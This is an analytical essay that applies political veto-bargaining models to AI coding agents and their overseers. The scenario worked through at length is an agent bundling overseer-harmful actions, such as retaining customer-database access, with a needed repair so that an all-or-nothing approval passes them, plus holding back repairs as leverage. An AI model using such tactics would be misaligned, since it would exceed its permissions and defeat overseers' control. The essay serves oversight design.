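# Could AI agents learn to bundle actions so that overseers cannot veto them selectively?

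## Proposals, vetoes and the size of what can be vetoed

An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that writes and changes software. It reads and edits files, runs commands and reports back. Many of these agents have to ask before they act. Here, the agent is the AI system that proposes actions and tries to maximise some objective, and the overseer is the person or body that can refuse them. How useful the power to refuse is depends partly on whether the overseer can refuse one part of a proposal and accept the rest. An agent might put an action the overseer would refuse into the same request as one the overseer badly wants. If the overseer can only accept or refuse the whole request, the unwanted action may be approved too.

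Legislatures have long bundled measures so that presidents and governors cannot veto them selectively, and most of the theory and evidence about this practice comes from politics. Applying either to an AI agent is an inference, because the theory describes idealised players and the evidence is about people. The situations are similar, though. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a review of the field, gives the example of a subordinate who offers a superior an alternative to current policy, which the superior may accept or reject.

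### From one command to a finished merge request

The smallest thing an overseer can usually refuse is a single command. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for approval before most commands and file edits. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, it shows the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, and asks whether to proceed. The user can agree once, agree and allow commands of that kind from then on, or decline. A single request can also contain several commands. Programmers often join commands with `&&`, which runs the second if the first succeeds, and Claude Code presents the joined commands as one request. If the user chooses not to be asked again, however, it saves a separate permission for each part that needs one, rather than one for the whole request.

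File changes come next in size. In the code editor VS Code, every edit has its own Keep and Undo controls, according to Microsoft's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*. In the guide's example, an agent makes ten changes to a file, nine of them correct, and the user can keep the nine and undo the other. In a related product, according to Microsoft's *What is GitHub Copilot Edits?*, a user can accept or undo changes to all files at once, to one file, or to one chunk of lines.

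A plan is larger than a single action. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes out the changes it intends to make, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user approves. According to Anthropic, the user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed with little further asking, approve it but still review each edit, or send it back for more planning. The first choice approves everything in the plan at once, while the second still lets the user veto individual edits.

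The largest thing an overseer may be asked to approve or veto is a finished job. GitHub's agent can complete a coding task by itself and then open a pull request, which is a set of changes that a reviewer can merge into the project's main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells reviewers to check the request thoroughly before merging. They can ask the agent for changes or add their own, but when they merge, they accept the whole request as it then stands.

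Veto granularity is the size of the smallest piece that the overseer can refuse while the rest goes ahead. It does not depend on the length of the request. An overseer who can undo any one of fifty edits has a fine-grained veto, but the veto is coarse if there are only two edits and the overseer must accept or reject both together.

### Terms from the study of legislatures

The proposer is whoever decides what to put up for approval, whether a legislature, a company's management or an AI agent. The status quo is what happens if the proposal is rejected. This can differ from the present situation; for example, a failing machine left alone usually gets worse.

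A package veto, which the US president has, is the power to accept or refuse a proposal only as a whole. An item veto, or line-item veto, is the power to strike single parts and let the rest stand. Miller (2017), in *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design*, adds a third and stronger kind, the constructive veto, which lets the executive rewrite a bill in any way that stays on its subject. A Claude Code user does something very similar when they edit the agent's plan in a text editor before the work starts. If a proposal contains four actions, a package veto allows two outcomes, all or nothing, while an item veto allows sixteen, one for each combination of actions the overseer might let through.

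Many constitutions also let the legislature override a veto, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. An agent normally cannot override its overseer, so veto models without overrides fit this case best.

Bundling means joining separate actions into one proposal so that the overseer has to judge them together. An omnibus bill bundles many measures that often have little to do with one another, and a rider is a smaller-scale example. The U.S. Senate glossary defines "rider" as an informal term for a "nongermane amendment", one unrelated to the bill's subject, or for an amendment to a spending bill that changes permanent law. According to USAFacts' *Legislative rider definition*, legislators often attach riders to larger bills, or to bills that must pass, because the provision might fail on its own.

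Bundling also has a legitimate use, the logroll, in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it values more. Casella and Macé (2021), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, discuss both explicit vote swaps and the implicit ones that arise when someone puts several issues into one bill. A logroll and a rider can look the same on paper, and only the payoffs distinguish them, so the analysis needs numbers.

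### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

The standard model of a proposer facing a veto comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They had in mind local referendums in which a school superintendent proposes a budget and voters approve or reject it. If voters reject it, the budget falls back to a level the law has fixed in advance. Only the superintendent can put a budget on the ballot. Romer and Rosenthal assumed that the superintendent wants as much money as possible, perhaps out of sincere belief in the schools.

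Cameron and McCarty reduce the model to two players on a line. Suppose the line represents spending in millions. The vetoer's ideal is 10, the proposer's is 25, and each prefers figures closer to its ideal. If the status quo is 6, which is 4 away from the vetoer's ideal, the vetoer will accept anything within 4 of that ideal, from 6 to 14. The proposer therefore offers 14, the acceptable figure closest to 25, and the vetoer accepts because 14 is no worse for it than 6. In general, if the vetoer's ideal point is *p* and the status quo *q* lies below it, the acceptable range runs from *q* to 2*p* − *q*.

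| Status quo | What the vetoer will accept | What the proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 to 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 to 14 | 14 |
| 9 | 9 to 11 | 11 |
| 10 | only 10 | nothing new |

The vetoer never refuses anything in this table, yet without the veto the result would be 25 in every row. The veto has this effect because the proposer anticipates it when choosing what to propose. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we cannot judge how strong a veto is by how often it is used. By inference, the same caution applies to an AI agent's approval log. A log with almost no refusals could come from an overseer whose veto keeps the agent's proposals modest, or from one who agrees to anything.

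A veto that shapes the proposal may still do little for its holder. When the status quo is 6, the outcome is 14, which is exactly as far from the vetoer's ideal of 10 as the status quo was. Both sides prefer everything strictly between 6 and 14 to the status quo, but the proposer moves first and, in Miller's account, takes almost all of the joint gain.

The table also shows that a worse status quo brings a bigger budget. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more money voters will approve for a new one, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for a worthwhile new bridge does not depend on the state of the old one. They apply the same point to a reform then before Congress, which would have required federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero every five years. The reform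 was meant to cut waste, but they suggest that for programmes nobody could bear to lose, it might instead strengthen the agencies, because refusing an agency's proposal would then mean having no programme at all.

All this rests on strong assumptions. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer knows exactly what the voters will accept, there is only one vote, and there is no logrolling. The limit to one vote matters less than one might expect. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by the political scientist David Primo that letting the proposer make new offers after each veto does not change the outcome, so long as both sides know each other's preferences. The proposer's knowledge matters more, because a proposer that has to guess what the vetoer will accept sometimes asks for too much and is vetoed.

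Vetoes also occur when the proposer does not think ahead. Miller calls such a proposer sincere rather than strategic. With the status quo at 6, a sincere legislature asks for 25 and is refused, so both sides stay at 6 although both would have preferred anything between 6 and 14. An AI agent that proposes whatever scores highest, without predicting how its overseer will respond, will behave like Miller's sincere legislature.

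The vetoer can gain the advantage if it can commit beforehand to what it will refuse. Suppose it announces that it will refuse everything except 10, and the proposer believes it. The proposer prefers 10 to 6, so it offers 10. Miller notes that carrying out the threat would mean refusing offers the vetoer would rather accept, so it is not obvious why anyone should believe it.

### Four actions and their payoffs

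Bundling requires separate actions, and a line represents only one quantity. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing service, and the agent could propose four actions. The figures below are invented for illustration and show how much better or worse off each side would be than if nothing happened.

| Action | Overseer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the failing service | +6 | +6 |
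| Rewrite a module in the agent's preferred style | −2 | +5 |
| Keep standing access to a customer database | −4 | +3 |
| Write full tests and documentation | +5 | −2 |

The agent's column shows only how its objective scores each action, not whether the agent has feelings. The objective gives a higher score to code in a certain style, but the overseer would have to re-check a module for little benefit. Database access would make later tasks easier to complete but would expose customers' data. Tests and documentation help the company but lower the agent's score, because its reward penalizes compute use.

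The table resembles the model in *Veto Institutions, Hostage-taking, and Tacit Cooperation* (Fox and Polborn, 2022), in which a legislature controlled by one party sends bills to an executive from the other. The model's universal projects benefit both parties equally, as the repair does here. Its partisan projects help one party at the other's expense, and are called good if the winner gains more than the loser loses, and bad otherwise. By that test, the rewrite is a good project for the agent (5 against 2), database access is a bad one (3 against 4), and the tests are a good project for the overseer. If every figure is divided by seven, the table becomes a case of the model, except that one bad project is missing on the overseer's side.

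Several assumptions hide in the numbers:

- The actions are separable, meaning that the value of each does not depend on whether the others go ahead. Payoffs therefore add up: the repair and the tests together are worth +11 to the overseer and +4 to the agent. Real software often breaks this rule, for instance when a rewrite makes the existing tests useless.
- Refusing everything gives both sides zero. Zero is only a baseline, and the service is still down. If an engineer could fix it by hand the same afternoon, the agent's repair would be worth far less than +6 to the overseer, for the same reason that a sound old bridge lowers what voters will pay for a new one.
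- Only the agent makes proposals, and it makes one. The overseer can refuse the rewrite but cannot order the tests if the agent leaves them out.
- Both sides know all eight figures, and the overseer reads and understands whatever is in the request. An overseer who is indifferent says yes, the tie-break that Romer and Rosenthal and Fox and Polborn also use.

Calling a project good or bad also requires treating a point in one column as worth a point in the other. This is natural when the columns belong to two political parties. It is much less so when they belong to a company's overseer and its software, and the company might reasonably care only about the overseer's column. This choice does not affect what the agent would propose or what the overseer would accept, because each looks only at its own figures.

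The agent now has fifteen possible proposals, from any one of these four actions to all four together. Does its choice among them depend on the size of what the overseer can veto? And which size of veto works best against an agent that bundles actions, taking into account the useful work the agent might leave out under a finer veto?

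## How bundling defeats an all-or-nothing veto

An overseer that must accept or veto a whole package of actions will accept it if the actions together leave the overseer no worse off, even if it would refuse some of them alone. The agent's problem is to find the acceptable package that is worth most to itself.

Suppose action *i* is worth *a*ᵢ to the agent and *o*ᵢ to the overseer, and let *x*ᵢ be 1 if the request contains the action and 0 if not. The agent then chooses the *x*ᵢ to maximize Σ *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, subject to Σ *o*ᵢ*x*ᵢ ≥ 0. The constraint applies only to the sum, so the agent can include an action that harms the overseer as long as the rest of the request makes up for it.

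### Filling the knapsack

This is a form of the knapsack problem, a standard computer science problem of filling a bag with the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit. Here an action's weight is the harm it does to the overseer, and the benefit of the actions the overseer wants sets the limit. The repair is worth 6 points to the overseer, so a request that contains it can include up to 6 points of harm. The rewrite does 2 points of harm and database access does 4, which together reach the limit exactly.

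| Request | Overseer | Agent | Overseer's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 6 | 6 | accepts |
| Repair, rewrite | 4 | 11 | accepts |
| Repair, rewrite, access | 0 | 14 | accepts |
| All four actions | 5 | 12 | accepts |
| Rewrite, access, tests | −1 | 6 | refuses |
| Rewrite, access | −6 | 8 | refuses |

The agent proposes the repair, the rewrite and the access together. The overseer gets 0 and the agent gets 14. An agent with no overseer would take the same three actions, because they are the ones with a positive figure in its own column. So the veto has changed nothing, even though the overseer read and understood the request and was free to refuse it.

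The tests need a little more care because they are the one action the overseer wants and the agent does not. Suppose the agent starts with a request for the repair and the tests, worth 11 to the overseer and 4 to the agent. It can do better by adding the rewrite (5 more for the agent, 2 less for the overseer), adding access (3 more, 4 less) or dropping the tests (2 more, 5 less). These changes are the items in the knapsack, the overseer's losses are their weights, and 11 is the weight limit. The losses total exactly 11, so the agent makes all three changes.

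Suppose the repair is worth 5 to the overseer instead of 6. The limit falls to 10, so the changes no longer all fit. The agent loses least by keeping the tests, so it proposes all four actions. The agent gets 12 and the overseer gets 4, which is 4 points more than the overseer got when the repair was worth 6.

The overseer gets any surplus the agent leaves unused, and here the agent leaves some only because its actions can't be divided. If the agent could write a fifth of the tests, that would add 1 to the overseer's payoff and take 0.4 from the agent's. The request would then be worth 0 to the overseer and 13.6 to the agent. This matches the outcome in Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, where the proposer can adjust the sum freely.

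The example also depends on what the overseer does when it is indifferent. With the repair at 6, an overseer that insisted on gaining at least one point would refuse the bundle that gives it 0. The agent's next best request would then be all four actions, which would give the overseer 5 points.

An overseer can't rely much on the best bundle being hard to find. Four actions make only fifteen possible requests, but twenty make more than a million, and nobody knows a method that solves every large knapsack problem quickly. Even so, a simple rule finds the best request in both of the cases above: take the changes in order of the agent's gain per point of harm to the overseer. For larger problems, fast methods come very close to the best answer.

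### Why a more valuable repair can make things worse

Fox and Polborn's model gives general conditions for what happened when the repair lost a point. In each period, two parties are equally likely to control the legislature, and the party that does may or may not also hold the executive. A universal project gives each party *u*. A good partisan project gives its own party *B* and reduces the other's payoff by 1 − *B*, with *B* above ½. A bad one gives its own party *b* and reduces the other's payoff by 1 − *b*, with *b* below ½. Every project lapses unless the legislature passes it again, so a veto leaves both parties with zero.

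When different parties hold the two branches and the executive has a package veto, Fox and Polborn prove that the legislature will propose one of four bills:

| Bill | Partisan projects joined to the universal one | What the executive's party gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | one good project for each party | *u* + 2*B* − 1 |
| Narrow | the legislature's good project | *u* − (1 − *B*) |
| Broad | both good projects and the legislature's bad one | *u* − (2 − 2*B* − *b*) |
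| Maximal | the legislature's good and bad projects | *u* − (2 − *B* − *b*) |

The legislature likes the maximal bill best and proposes it whenever the executive will accept it. The executive accepts when *u* is at least 2 − *B* − *b*, the total loss to the executive's party from the legislature's two projects.

If *u* is lower, the choice depends on *B* + *b*. Going from the narrow bill to the broad one adds a good project for the executive's party and a bad one for the legislature's. This changes each party's payoff by *B* + *b* − 1, so they agree on which of the two bills is better. If *B* + *b* is above 1, the legislature proposes the broad bill when *u* is at least 2 − 2*B* − *b*. If *B* + *b* is below 1, it proposes the narrow bill when *u* is at least 1 − *B*. If *u* is below the relevant threshold, it proposes the neutral bill.

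In the coding example, *B* is 5/7 and *b* is 3/7. Multiplying by seven to return to the original scale gives thresholds at repair values of 1 and 6, so the original repair, worth 6, is exactly at the upper threshold. The example omits the bad project, which is worth 3 to the overseer and −4 to the agent. Adding it would change nothing, because none of the four bills contains it.

The next table applies the model to the example. Unlike in the earlier calculation, both sides now value the repair equally.

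| Value of the repair to each side | Actions proposed | Overseer | Agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | repair, rewrite, tests | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 | all four | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 5.9 | all four | 4.9 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| 6 | repair, rewrite, access | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 7.5 | repair, rewrite, access | 1.5 | 15.5 | 8.5 |

Between thresholds, both sides gain as the repair becomes more valuable. At a threshold, the agent can get a more lopsided request approved, and the average drops because the new request either adds a bad project or leaves out a good one. In both cases the overseer loses more than the agent gains. At the threshold of 6, for instance, the agent gains 2.1 and the overseer loses 4.9. The repair has to be worth almost 1.5 points more before the average recovers.

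Fox and Polborn use the average to measure welfare because either party may turn out to be the proposer. An AI agent and its overseer do not swap roles, so the overseer's column is more relevant, and its falls are much larger. Even a slightly better fallback could therefore be very valuable to an overseer near a threshold. If a manual workaround lowers the value of the agent's repair from 6 to 5.9, the overseer ends up about 5 points better off.

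In this model, the package veto never makes the average worse than having no veto, but above the top threshold it makes no difference. Fox and Polborn make the general point that the more valuable the universal project is, the more pork (projects that serve one side's supporters) the legislature can add to it. They also expect people to resist more than the model predicts. In bargaining experiments, people sometimes refuse offers that would have made them money, and proposers tend to offer more than they need to.

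Repeated dealings may also restrain the proposer. The parties in the model can settle into passing the neutral bill every time, because each knows that if it takes more, the other will do the same when its turn comes. This works only if they care enough about the future. With the example's figures and an even chance that one party holds both branches, each party must value the next period at 80% or more of the present one when the universal project is just below the upper threshold. At the threshold, 71% is enough, because the lopsided bills that would follow a breakdown are worse for both parties on average. An overseer cannot retaliate this way, since it never makes the proposals. It could stop using the agent, but Fox and Polborn's model has no equivalent of that.

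Bundling can also delay an action that both sides want. *Gridlock, leverage, and policy bundling* (Lee, 2020) models bargaining in which new measures arise over time. A player may block or delay a measure that everyone prefers to the status quo in order to bundle it later with a divisive one that would fail alone. A coding agent might similarly hold back a repair it could make today until it also wanted database access, then propose the two together, though this is an inference from a model of politicians.

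*Legislative hostage-taking* (Andreottola and Lee, 2025) reports a more favourable result for hostage-taking in politics. In its two-period model with elections, the tactic is credible only if the divisive policy benefits the voter, who is then better off for it. The paper adds that hostage-taking can also lead to wasteful distortions of policy, which may leave the voter worse off. The favourable result does not carry over to AI agents, because there is no equivalent of the voter between an agent and its overseer.

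### How often the size of the veto matters

This shows that a package veto can fail badly, but not how often a finer veto would have changed the result. Political scientists have disagreed about that.

In a two-issue example from a geometric model of budgeting, John Carter and David Schap (1987) found in *Executive veto, legislative override, and structure-induced equilibrium* that a more permissive veto rule gave the executive more power, although total spending showed no similar pattern. In *Line-Item Veto*, Carter and Schap (1990) argued that the predicted effects of an item veto for the president arise "only in select settings", although both its supporters and its opponents assumed that it would matter a great deal.

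Brown (2012), in *The Item Veto's Sting*, accepts their geometry but disputes how rare those settings are. He begins with the claim that most real bills involve more than one issue. In his example, President Gerald Ford vetoed a bill authorising $3.3 billion of military spending because one clause would have made him tell Congress in advance about planned base closures. Ford had no major objection to the spending. Congress soon passed a nearly identical bill with the same spending and a modified clause, and Ford signed it.

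Suppose, with invented numbers, that a governor and a legislature are bargaining over spending on highways and schools. We measure each in millions above or below the governor's ideal. Highway spending is now 3 million above that ideal, and school spending is 4 million below. The legislature wants highway spending to be 10 million above the governor's ideal and agrees with the governor about schools.

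If the governor and the legislature deal with the issues separately, highway spending stays at 3, because the governor refuses any increase and the legislature will not propose a cut. School spending rises to the level they both want. The governor started 5 away from her ideal (the long side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4) and is now 3 away.

If the legislature puts both issues in one bill, it can fix the schools and raise highways to 5 above the governor's ideal. She is still 5 away, as far from her ideal as before, so she accepts, even though the unwanted highway increase cancels her whole gain from the school money. This works like the knapsack, with quantities that the proposer can adjust freely. With an item veto, she could strike the highway increase and keep the school money.

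On a graph with one issue along each axis, the governor will accept a package anywhere inside a circle that is centered on her ideal point and passes through the status quo. If she can judge the issues separately, she will accept only points within a rectangle that fits inside the circle and has the status quo at one corner. The legislature benefits from bundling when it can reach a point inside the circle but outside the rectangle. The rectangle covers at most 64% of the circle. Adding issues gives the legislature more room, because the equivalent box fills at most 37% of the sphere with three issues and less than 1% with ten.

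Brown ran a simulation to estimate how often this room matters. He drew random positions for the governor, the legislature and the status quo 100,000 times for each number of issues from one to ten, and compared bundled with separate bargaining. With two issues, an item veto left the governor better off in 50.5% of trials. On average, it increased her gain over the status quo by 38.4% and reduced the legislature's by 21.7%. With three issues, it helped her in 75.3% of trials. With five, it more than doubled her average gain.

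In the simulation, longer bills under a package veto benefited the legislature more than the governor. The legislature could get exactly what it wanted in about half the trials, regardless of the number of issues. In those trials, its average gain rose from 114 units with one issue to 301 with five, while the governor's rose only from 83 to 96.

Brown then changed some of the assumptions. In one version, the governor refused anything that gained her less than five units, and the legislature lost ten units for every issue it put in the bill, to reflect the effort of getting more people to agree. The item veto still increased the governor's average gain by 34.7% with two issues, though the legislature's loss fell to 15.4%. In another version, he replaced the random positions with ones estimated from congressional votes in 1967–68 and 2009–10. The item veto then increased the governor's average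 gain by 34% to 36%.

These checks support the size of the effect better than its frequency. We can derive Brown's frequencies by hand. An item veto helps the governor only if the legislature's position is closer to hers than the status quo is on some issues and further away on others. If it is closer on every issue, she has nothing to strike, and if it is further away on every issue, the legislature has no gain to offer her in a trade. When all positions are drawn at random from the same distribution, closer and further are equally likely on each issue. A mixture then occurs half the time with two issues and three quarters of the time with three, which is almost exactly what Brown found. The same reasoning applies to the positions from Congress, since the two scores he used for each member were nearly unrelated.

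The 50.5% results mostly from drawing positions independently. Real preferences often go together. A governor who dislikes a legislature's tax policy may well dislike its schools policy too, which makes bills that mix liked and disliked provisions rarer. But legislatures do not choose the contents of a bill at random, and Brown points out that if they choose the issues strategically, the item veto could have an even larger effect than in his simulation. Strategic choice seems more important than correlated preferences for an AI agent that can decide what goes into a request, because the agent needs only one action that the overseer wants and one that the overseer would refuse.

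Brown's model has other limits. His players bargain once and follow fixed strategies. Like Fox and Polborn, he assumes that each side knows exactly what the other wants. He also warns that models of this kind may fit budgets less well, because a failure to agree can shut the government down.

### When one side knows less

The calculation assumes that the overseer has complete knowledge and can therefore tell what a request is worth. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study what happens when the overseer often cannot tell in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*. In their model, a proposer privately sees several possible policies and proposes one, which the responder may or may not be able to evaluate.

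In the main example, there are eight policies, and the responder can evaluate the proposal only a quarter of the time. Each policy gives the proposer some amount *x* and the responder 2 − *x*, so the proposer's favourite is often bad for the responder. If she always approved proposals she could not evaluate, the proposer would pick its favourite too often. If she always refused them, the proposer would offer only policies that benefit both, and refusing would be a mistake. In equilibrium, she approves 17% of the proposals she cannot evaluate. About 84% of proposals would benefit both sides, but only 34% of all proposals pass.

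Both sides lose from this. The proposer averages 0.58 and the responder 0.10, but they could have averaged 1.47 and 0.53 if the proposer could commit to mutually beneficial offers. The problem gets worse when there are more policies to choose from. A responder who can never evaluate proposals accepts when there are up to three policies and refuses when there are four or more.

Bundling lets an agent propose more things, which could make an overseer who cannot check requests more suspicious of all of them, including the good ones. This is an inference from Ali and colleagues' model, and the comparison is loose because they draw each policy independently, while bundles made from the same four actions overlap. Still, it suggests that when the overseer is wary and poorly informed, the ability to bundle may be worth less to an agent than the knapsack calculation implies.

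The proposer also has to work out what the other side will accept, and there is some direct evidence on whether language models do this. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had the model Qwen3-Next-80B play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One of them chose a single plan to put to a vote, and any of the three could block it. All the payoffs were visible. In one game, the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42. The proposer offered a plan paying 77, 33 and 71, which was worse than the fallback for the second group, and that group's representative refused it. The proposer could have offered 57, 47 and 50, which was better than the fallback for every group.

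When the proposer saw only the payoffs and a reminder that it needed all three votes, 6 of 60 games ended in an agreement. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, 31 of 60 did. It chose the acceptable plan that was best for its own group in only 2 games without these counts and 14 games with them. Across both versions, the voters rejected all 83 offers that would have reduced one group's points and approved all 37 that helped everyone.

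In these games, Qwen3-Next-80B behaved much more like Miller's sincere legislature than like the agent in the knapsack problem. It asked for too much and was refused, although finding the best acceptable plan took only a few comparisons. The model is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. It also chose from ready-made plans, so the games do not test whether a model would assemble a bundle itself. Each game ended after one offer, and the model received no training between games that could have made it better at predicting refusals.

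## What an item veto prevents, what it costs and what it did to budgets

Suppose the overseer in the coding example can reject individual actions and approve the rest. If the agent again asks for the repair, the rewrite and the database access together, the overseer approves the repair and rejects the other two, so the agent gains nothing by bundling them.

The agent leaves out the tests for a different reason. The overseer wants them, but the agent loses 2 points by including them. Under a package veto, the agent sometimes includes them anyway so that the overseer will accept something the agent wants. Under an item veto, the overseer would keep the tests and strike the item the agent wants, so an agent that thinks ahead proposes only the repair, and each side gets 6 points.

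This is a large improvement for the overseer, who got 0 under the package veto. But a request for the repair, the rewrite and the tests would give both sides more, because each would give up 2 points to gain 5 and end up with 9. The item veto prevents this logroll as well as hostage-taking.

### Better for the overseer, worse on average

Fox and Polborn prove the same result in general in their model. When different parties hold the legislature and the executive, only the universal project passes under an item veto. The next table compares the two vetoes at the earlier repair values, with both sides valuing the repair equally.

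| Value of the repair | Package veto: overseer, agent | Item veto: overseer, agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.9, 3.9 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1 | 0, 7 | 1, 1 |
| 5.9 | 4.9, 11.9 | 5.9, 5.9 |
| 6 | 0, 14 | 6, 6 |
| 7.5 | 1.5, 15.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

The overseer does better with the item veto in every row except the first. In that row, the repair is worth too little to make up for the rewrite, so under a package veto the agent has to add the tests, which benefits the overseer.

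If we average the two sides instead, the package veto's result is 1 to 3 points higher in every row. In Fox and Polborn's model, the item veto has the higher average only if two conditions hold. The universal project must be valuable enough for the executive to accept the maximal bill, and the legislature's two partisan projects must together harm the other party more than they benefit their own (*B* + *b* below 1). The example fails the second condition because the agent gains 8 points from the rewrite and the access, while the overseer loses 6.

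A small change in the payoffs reverses the result. If the access is worth only 1 to the agent and lowers the overseer's payoff by 6, and the repair is worth 8 to each, the agent still gets all three actions approved under a package veto. The overseer then gets 0 and the agent gets 14, for an average of 7. Under an item veto, each gets 8.

When *B* + *b* is above 1, the item veto has a lower average than no veto, though the average matters less to a company that never swaps roles with its agent.

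### When the two sides deal repeatedly

Repeated play can reverse the ranking of the averages, because Fox and Polborn's parties can cooperate by passing the neutral bill every time (in the example, the repair, the rewrite and the tests). Cooperation is easier to sustain when the parties would get less after it broke down, so a veto that works badly in a single round can work well over many rounds.

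With the example's figures and an even chance that one party holds both branches, parties can sustain cooperation under an item veto only if each values the next period at least 67% as much as the present one. Under a package veto, the minimum is 80% when the repair's value is just below the upper threshold. If the parties value the next period 75% as much and the repair is worth 5.9, they can cooperate under an item veto and average 8.9 per period. Under a package veto, cooperation would break down and they would average about 7.7. The item veto has this advantage over the package veto unless *B* + *b* is below 1 and the universal project is valuable enough for the executive to accept the maximal bill. The item veto supports cooperation better than any other rule in the model when *B* + *b* is above 1, but when it is below 1, having no veto supports cooperation at least as well as any other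 rule.

An agent and its overseer do not take turns proposing, but a simpler understanding could restore the logroll. Suppose the agent keeps offering the repair, the rewrite and the tests until the overseer strikes the rewrite, and then offers only the repair. An overseer who strikes the rewrite gets 11 once and 6 each time afterwards, while one who accepts it gets 9 every time. The overseer does at least as well by accepting the rewrite if they value the next request at 40% or more of the present one.

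This calculation uses invented figures and requires an agent that remembers how the overseer treated earlier requests. The same memory would allow a worse arrangement, in which the agent stops making repairs whenever the overseer strikes something. That would bring hostage-taking back under an item veto, although the agent would lose 6 points each time it carried out the threat.

### Why pork can survive an item veto

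*Executive veto power and credit claiming* (Indridason, 2010) models a legislature of many members instead of a single party. A bill sets spending on a public good, which everyone values, and can include a pork project for each member's district. Each member wants their own project but would rather not pay for anyone else's. One member writes the bill, a majority must pass it, and a larger majority can override a veto. The executive dislikes all the pork and, in the main case, wants more of the public good than the legislators do.

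Under a package veto, the member who writes the bill can offer the executive extra spending on the public good in return for accepting some pork. Under an item veto, this bargain fails because, once the bill arrives, the executive does best by keeping the extra spending and striking the pork, whatever it promised beforehand. The member expects this and never offers more of the public good than the legislators want. The agent leaves the tests out of its request for the same reason. Even an executive that only mildly dislikes pork loses the bargain, because it cannot credibly promise to leave the pork alone.

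In Indridason's model, an item veto helps get rid of pork if legislators care only about what finally passes. But he also assumes that voters reward a legislator for getting a project into the bill, even if the executive later strikes it. That gives members a reason to vote for bills full of projects that will not survive, and the proposer can use those projects to protect her own.

In his numerical example, overriding a veto takes the votes of five of the seven legislators. If the proposer included only her own project, the executive would strike it and the other six would let the veto stand, so she includes everyone's. Her project costs 5, and the others cost 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 15. The executive needs three legislators to sustain its veto, so it keeps three of the cheapest projects, including hers, and strikes the other four. The three legislators whose projects survive support the veto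 because they no longer have to pay for the rest. The surviving projects cost 14 in total. Under a package veto, only the proposer's project would have passed, at a cost of 5.

This depends on the legislature voting on all the vetoed items together. If it votes on each one separately, each project has only one supporter, so the veto removes all the pork. An AI agent normally cannot override its overseer and has no fellow legislators to win over, so Indridason's reason for expecting more pork does not apply to it. But his point about the lost bargain still applies whenever an overseer cannot commit to leaving something alone.

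### What happened to state budgets

Politicians have usually promoted the item veto as a way to cut spending. In 1987 President Ronald Reagan asked Congress for the power that 43 governors had, so that he could remove "those items that would never survive on their own". According to *Item Veto* (Bellamy, 1988), governors could almost always use it only on spending bills, and every state with an item veto let the legislature override it. Eleven states also let the governor reduce an item instead of striking it.

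*The Line Item Veto and Public Sector Budgets* (Holtz-Eakin, 1988) examines whether the item veto affected budgets in 48 states from 1966 to 1983. Holtz-Eakin first averaged each state's figures over the whole period and compared the states, allowing for differences in population, income, federal and local grants, assets and debt. States with an item veto did not spend significantly less in any of his three categories. Their capital spending, which pays for projects such as roads and buildings, was about 22% higher.

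That comparison is weaker than it looks because almost every state had an item veto, so the result depends on how some 41 states differed from about seven others. Four of the seven were in New England, and another, North Carolina, gave its governor no veto of any kind. The best estimate is that the item veto reduced current spending, which covers day-to-day costs, by about 1%. The 95% margin of error, calculated from Holtz-Eakin's figures, runs from a cut of about 12% to a rise of about 11%, which is too wide to show that the veto had no effect.

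Holtz-Eakin then compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as a tradition of thrift. Hardly any state gained or lost the item veto in those years, so he could not compare budgets before and after its adoption. Instead, he asked whether changes in party control affected budgets differently in states that had it. The veto should matter most to a governor who faces a legislature run by the other party but has enough allies there to prevent an override. Governors were in that position in 14% of his observations. The table gives his estimates of the veto's effect in those cases, in 1972 dollars per resident. Total spending is the sum of his categories.

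| Effect of the item veto | Democratic governor | Republican governor |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | −22.11 | −0.60 |
| Capital spending | +0.75 | −10.68 |
| Grants to local governments | +13.16 | +5.13 |
| Total spending | −8.20 | −6.15 |
| Tax revenue | +7.49 | +15.59 |
| Other revenue | −11.38 | −5.39 |
| Deficit | −4.31 | −16.35 |

The $22 fall under Democratic governors is about a tenth of current spending, but more than half of it reappears as grants to local governments. Total spending falls by only about 2% under Democrats and a little over 1% under Republicans. Under Republican governors, the deficit falls more because of higher revenue than because of lower spending. Holtz-Eakin calculated these totals from all his estimates, including ones that could easily be due to chance, so the small figures mean little.

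In these results, governors seem to have changed what the money was for more than they cut the total. Marginal Revolution's *Line-item vetoes won’t cut spending* (2006) quotes testimony in which the economist Robert Reischauer drew the same conclusion from the state studies. He thought a presidential item veto would have little effect on total spending but could replace Congress's priorities with the president's.

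A better test of that idea is whether governors get the budgets they ask for. *A Survey of the Impact of Budget Rules on State Taxation, Spending* (Krol, 1997) describes a study by Dearden and Husted that measured the gap between the spending each governor proposed and what the state spent from 1983 to 1989. The gap was smaller for governors with an item veto. It was smaller still if they could also reduce items, or if they faced a hostile legislature but had enough votes to prevent an override. We would expect this if the veto gives governors more bargaining power. However, governors may choose their proposals with the legislature's reaction in mind, so a small gap could also mean that the governor asked for less.

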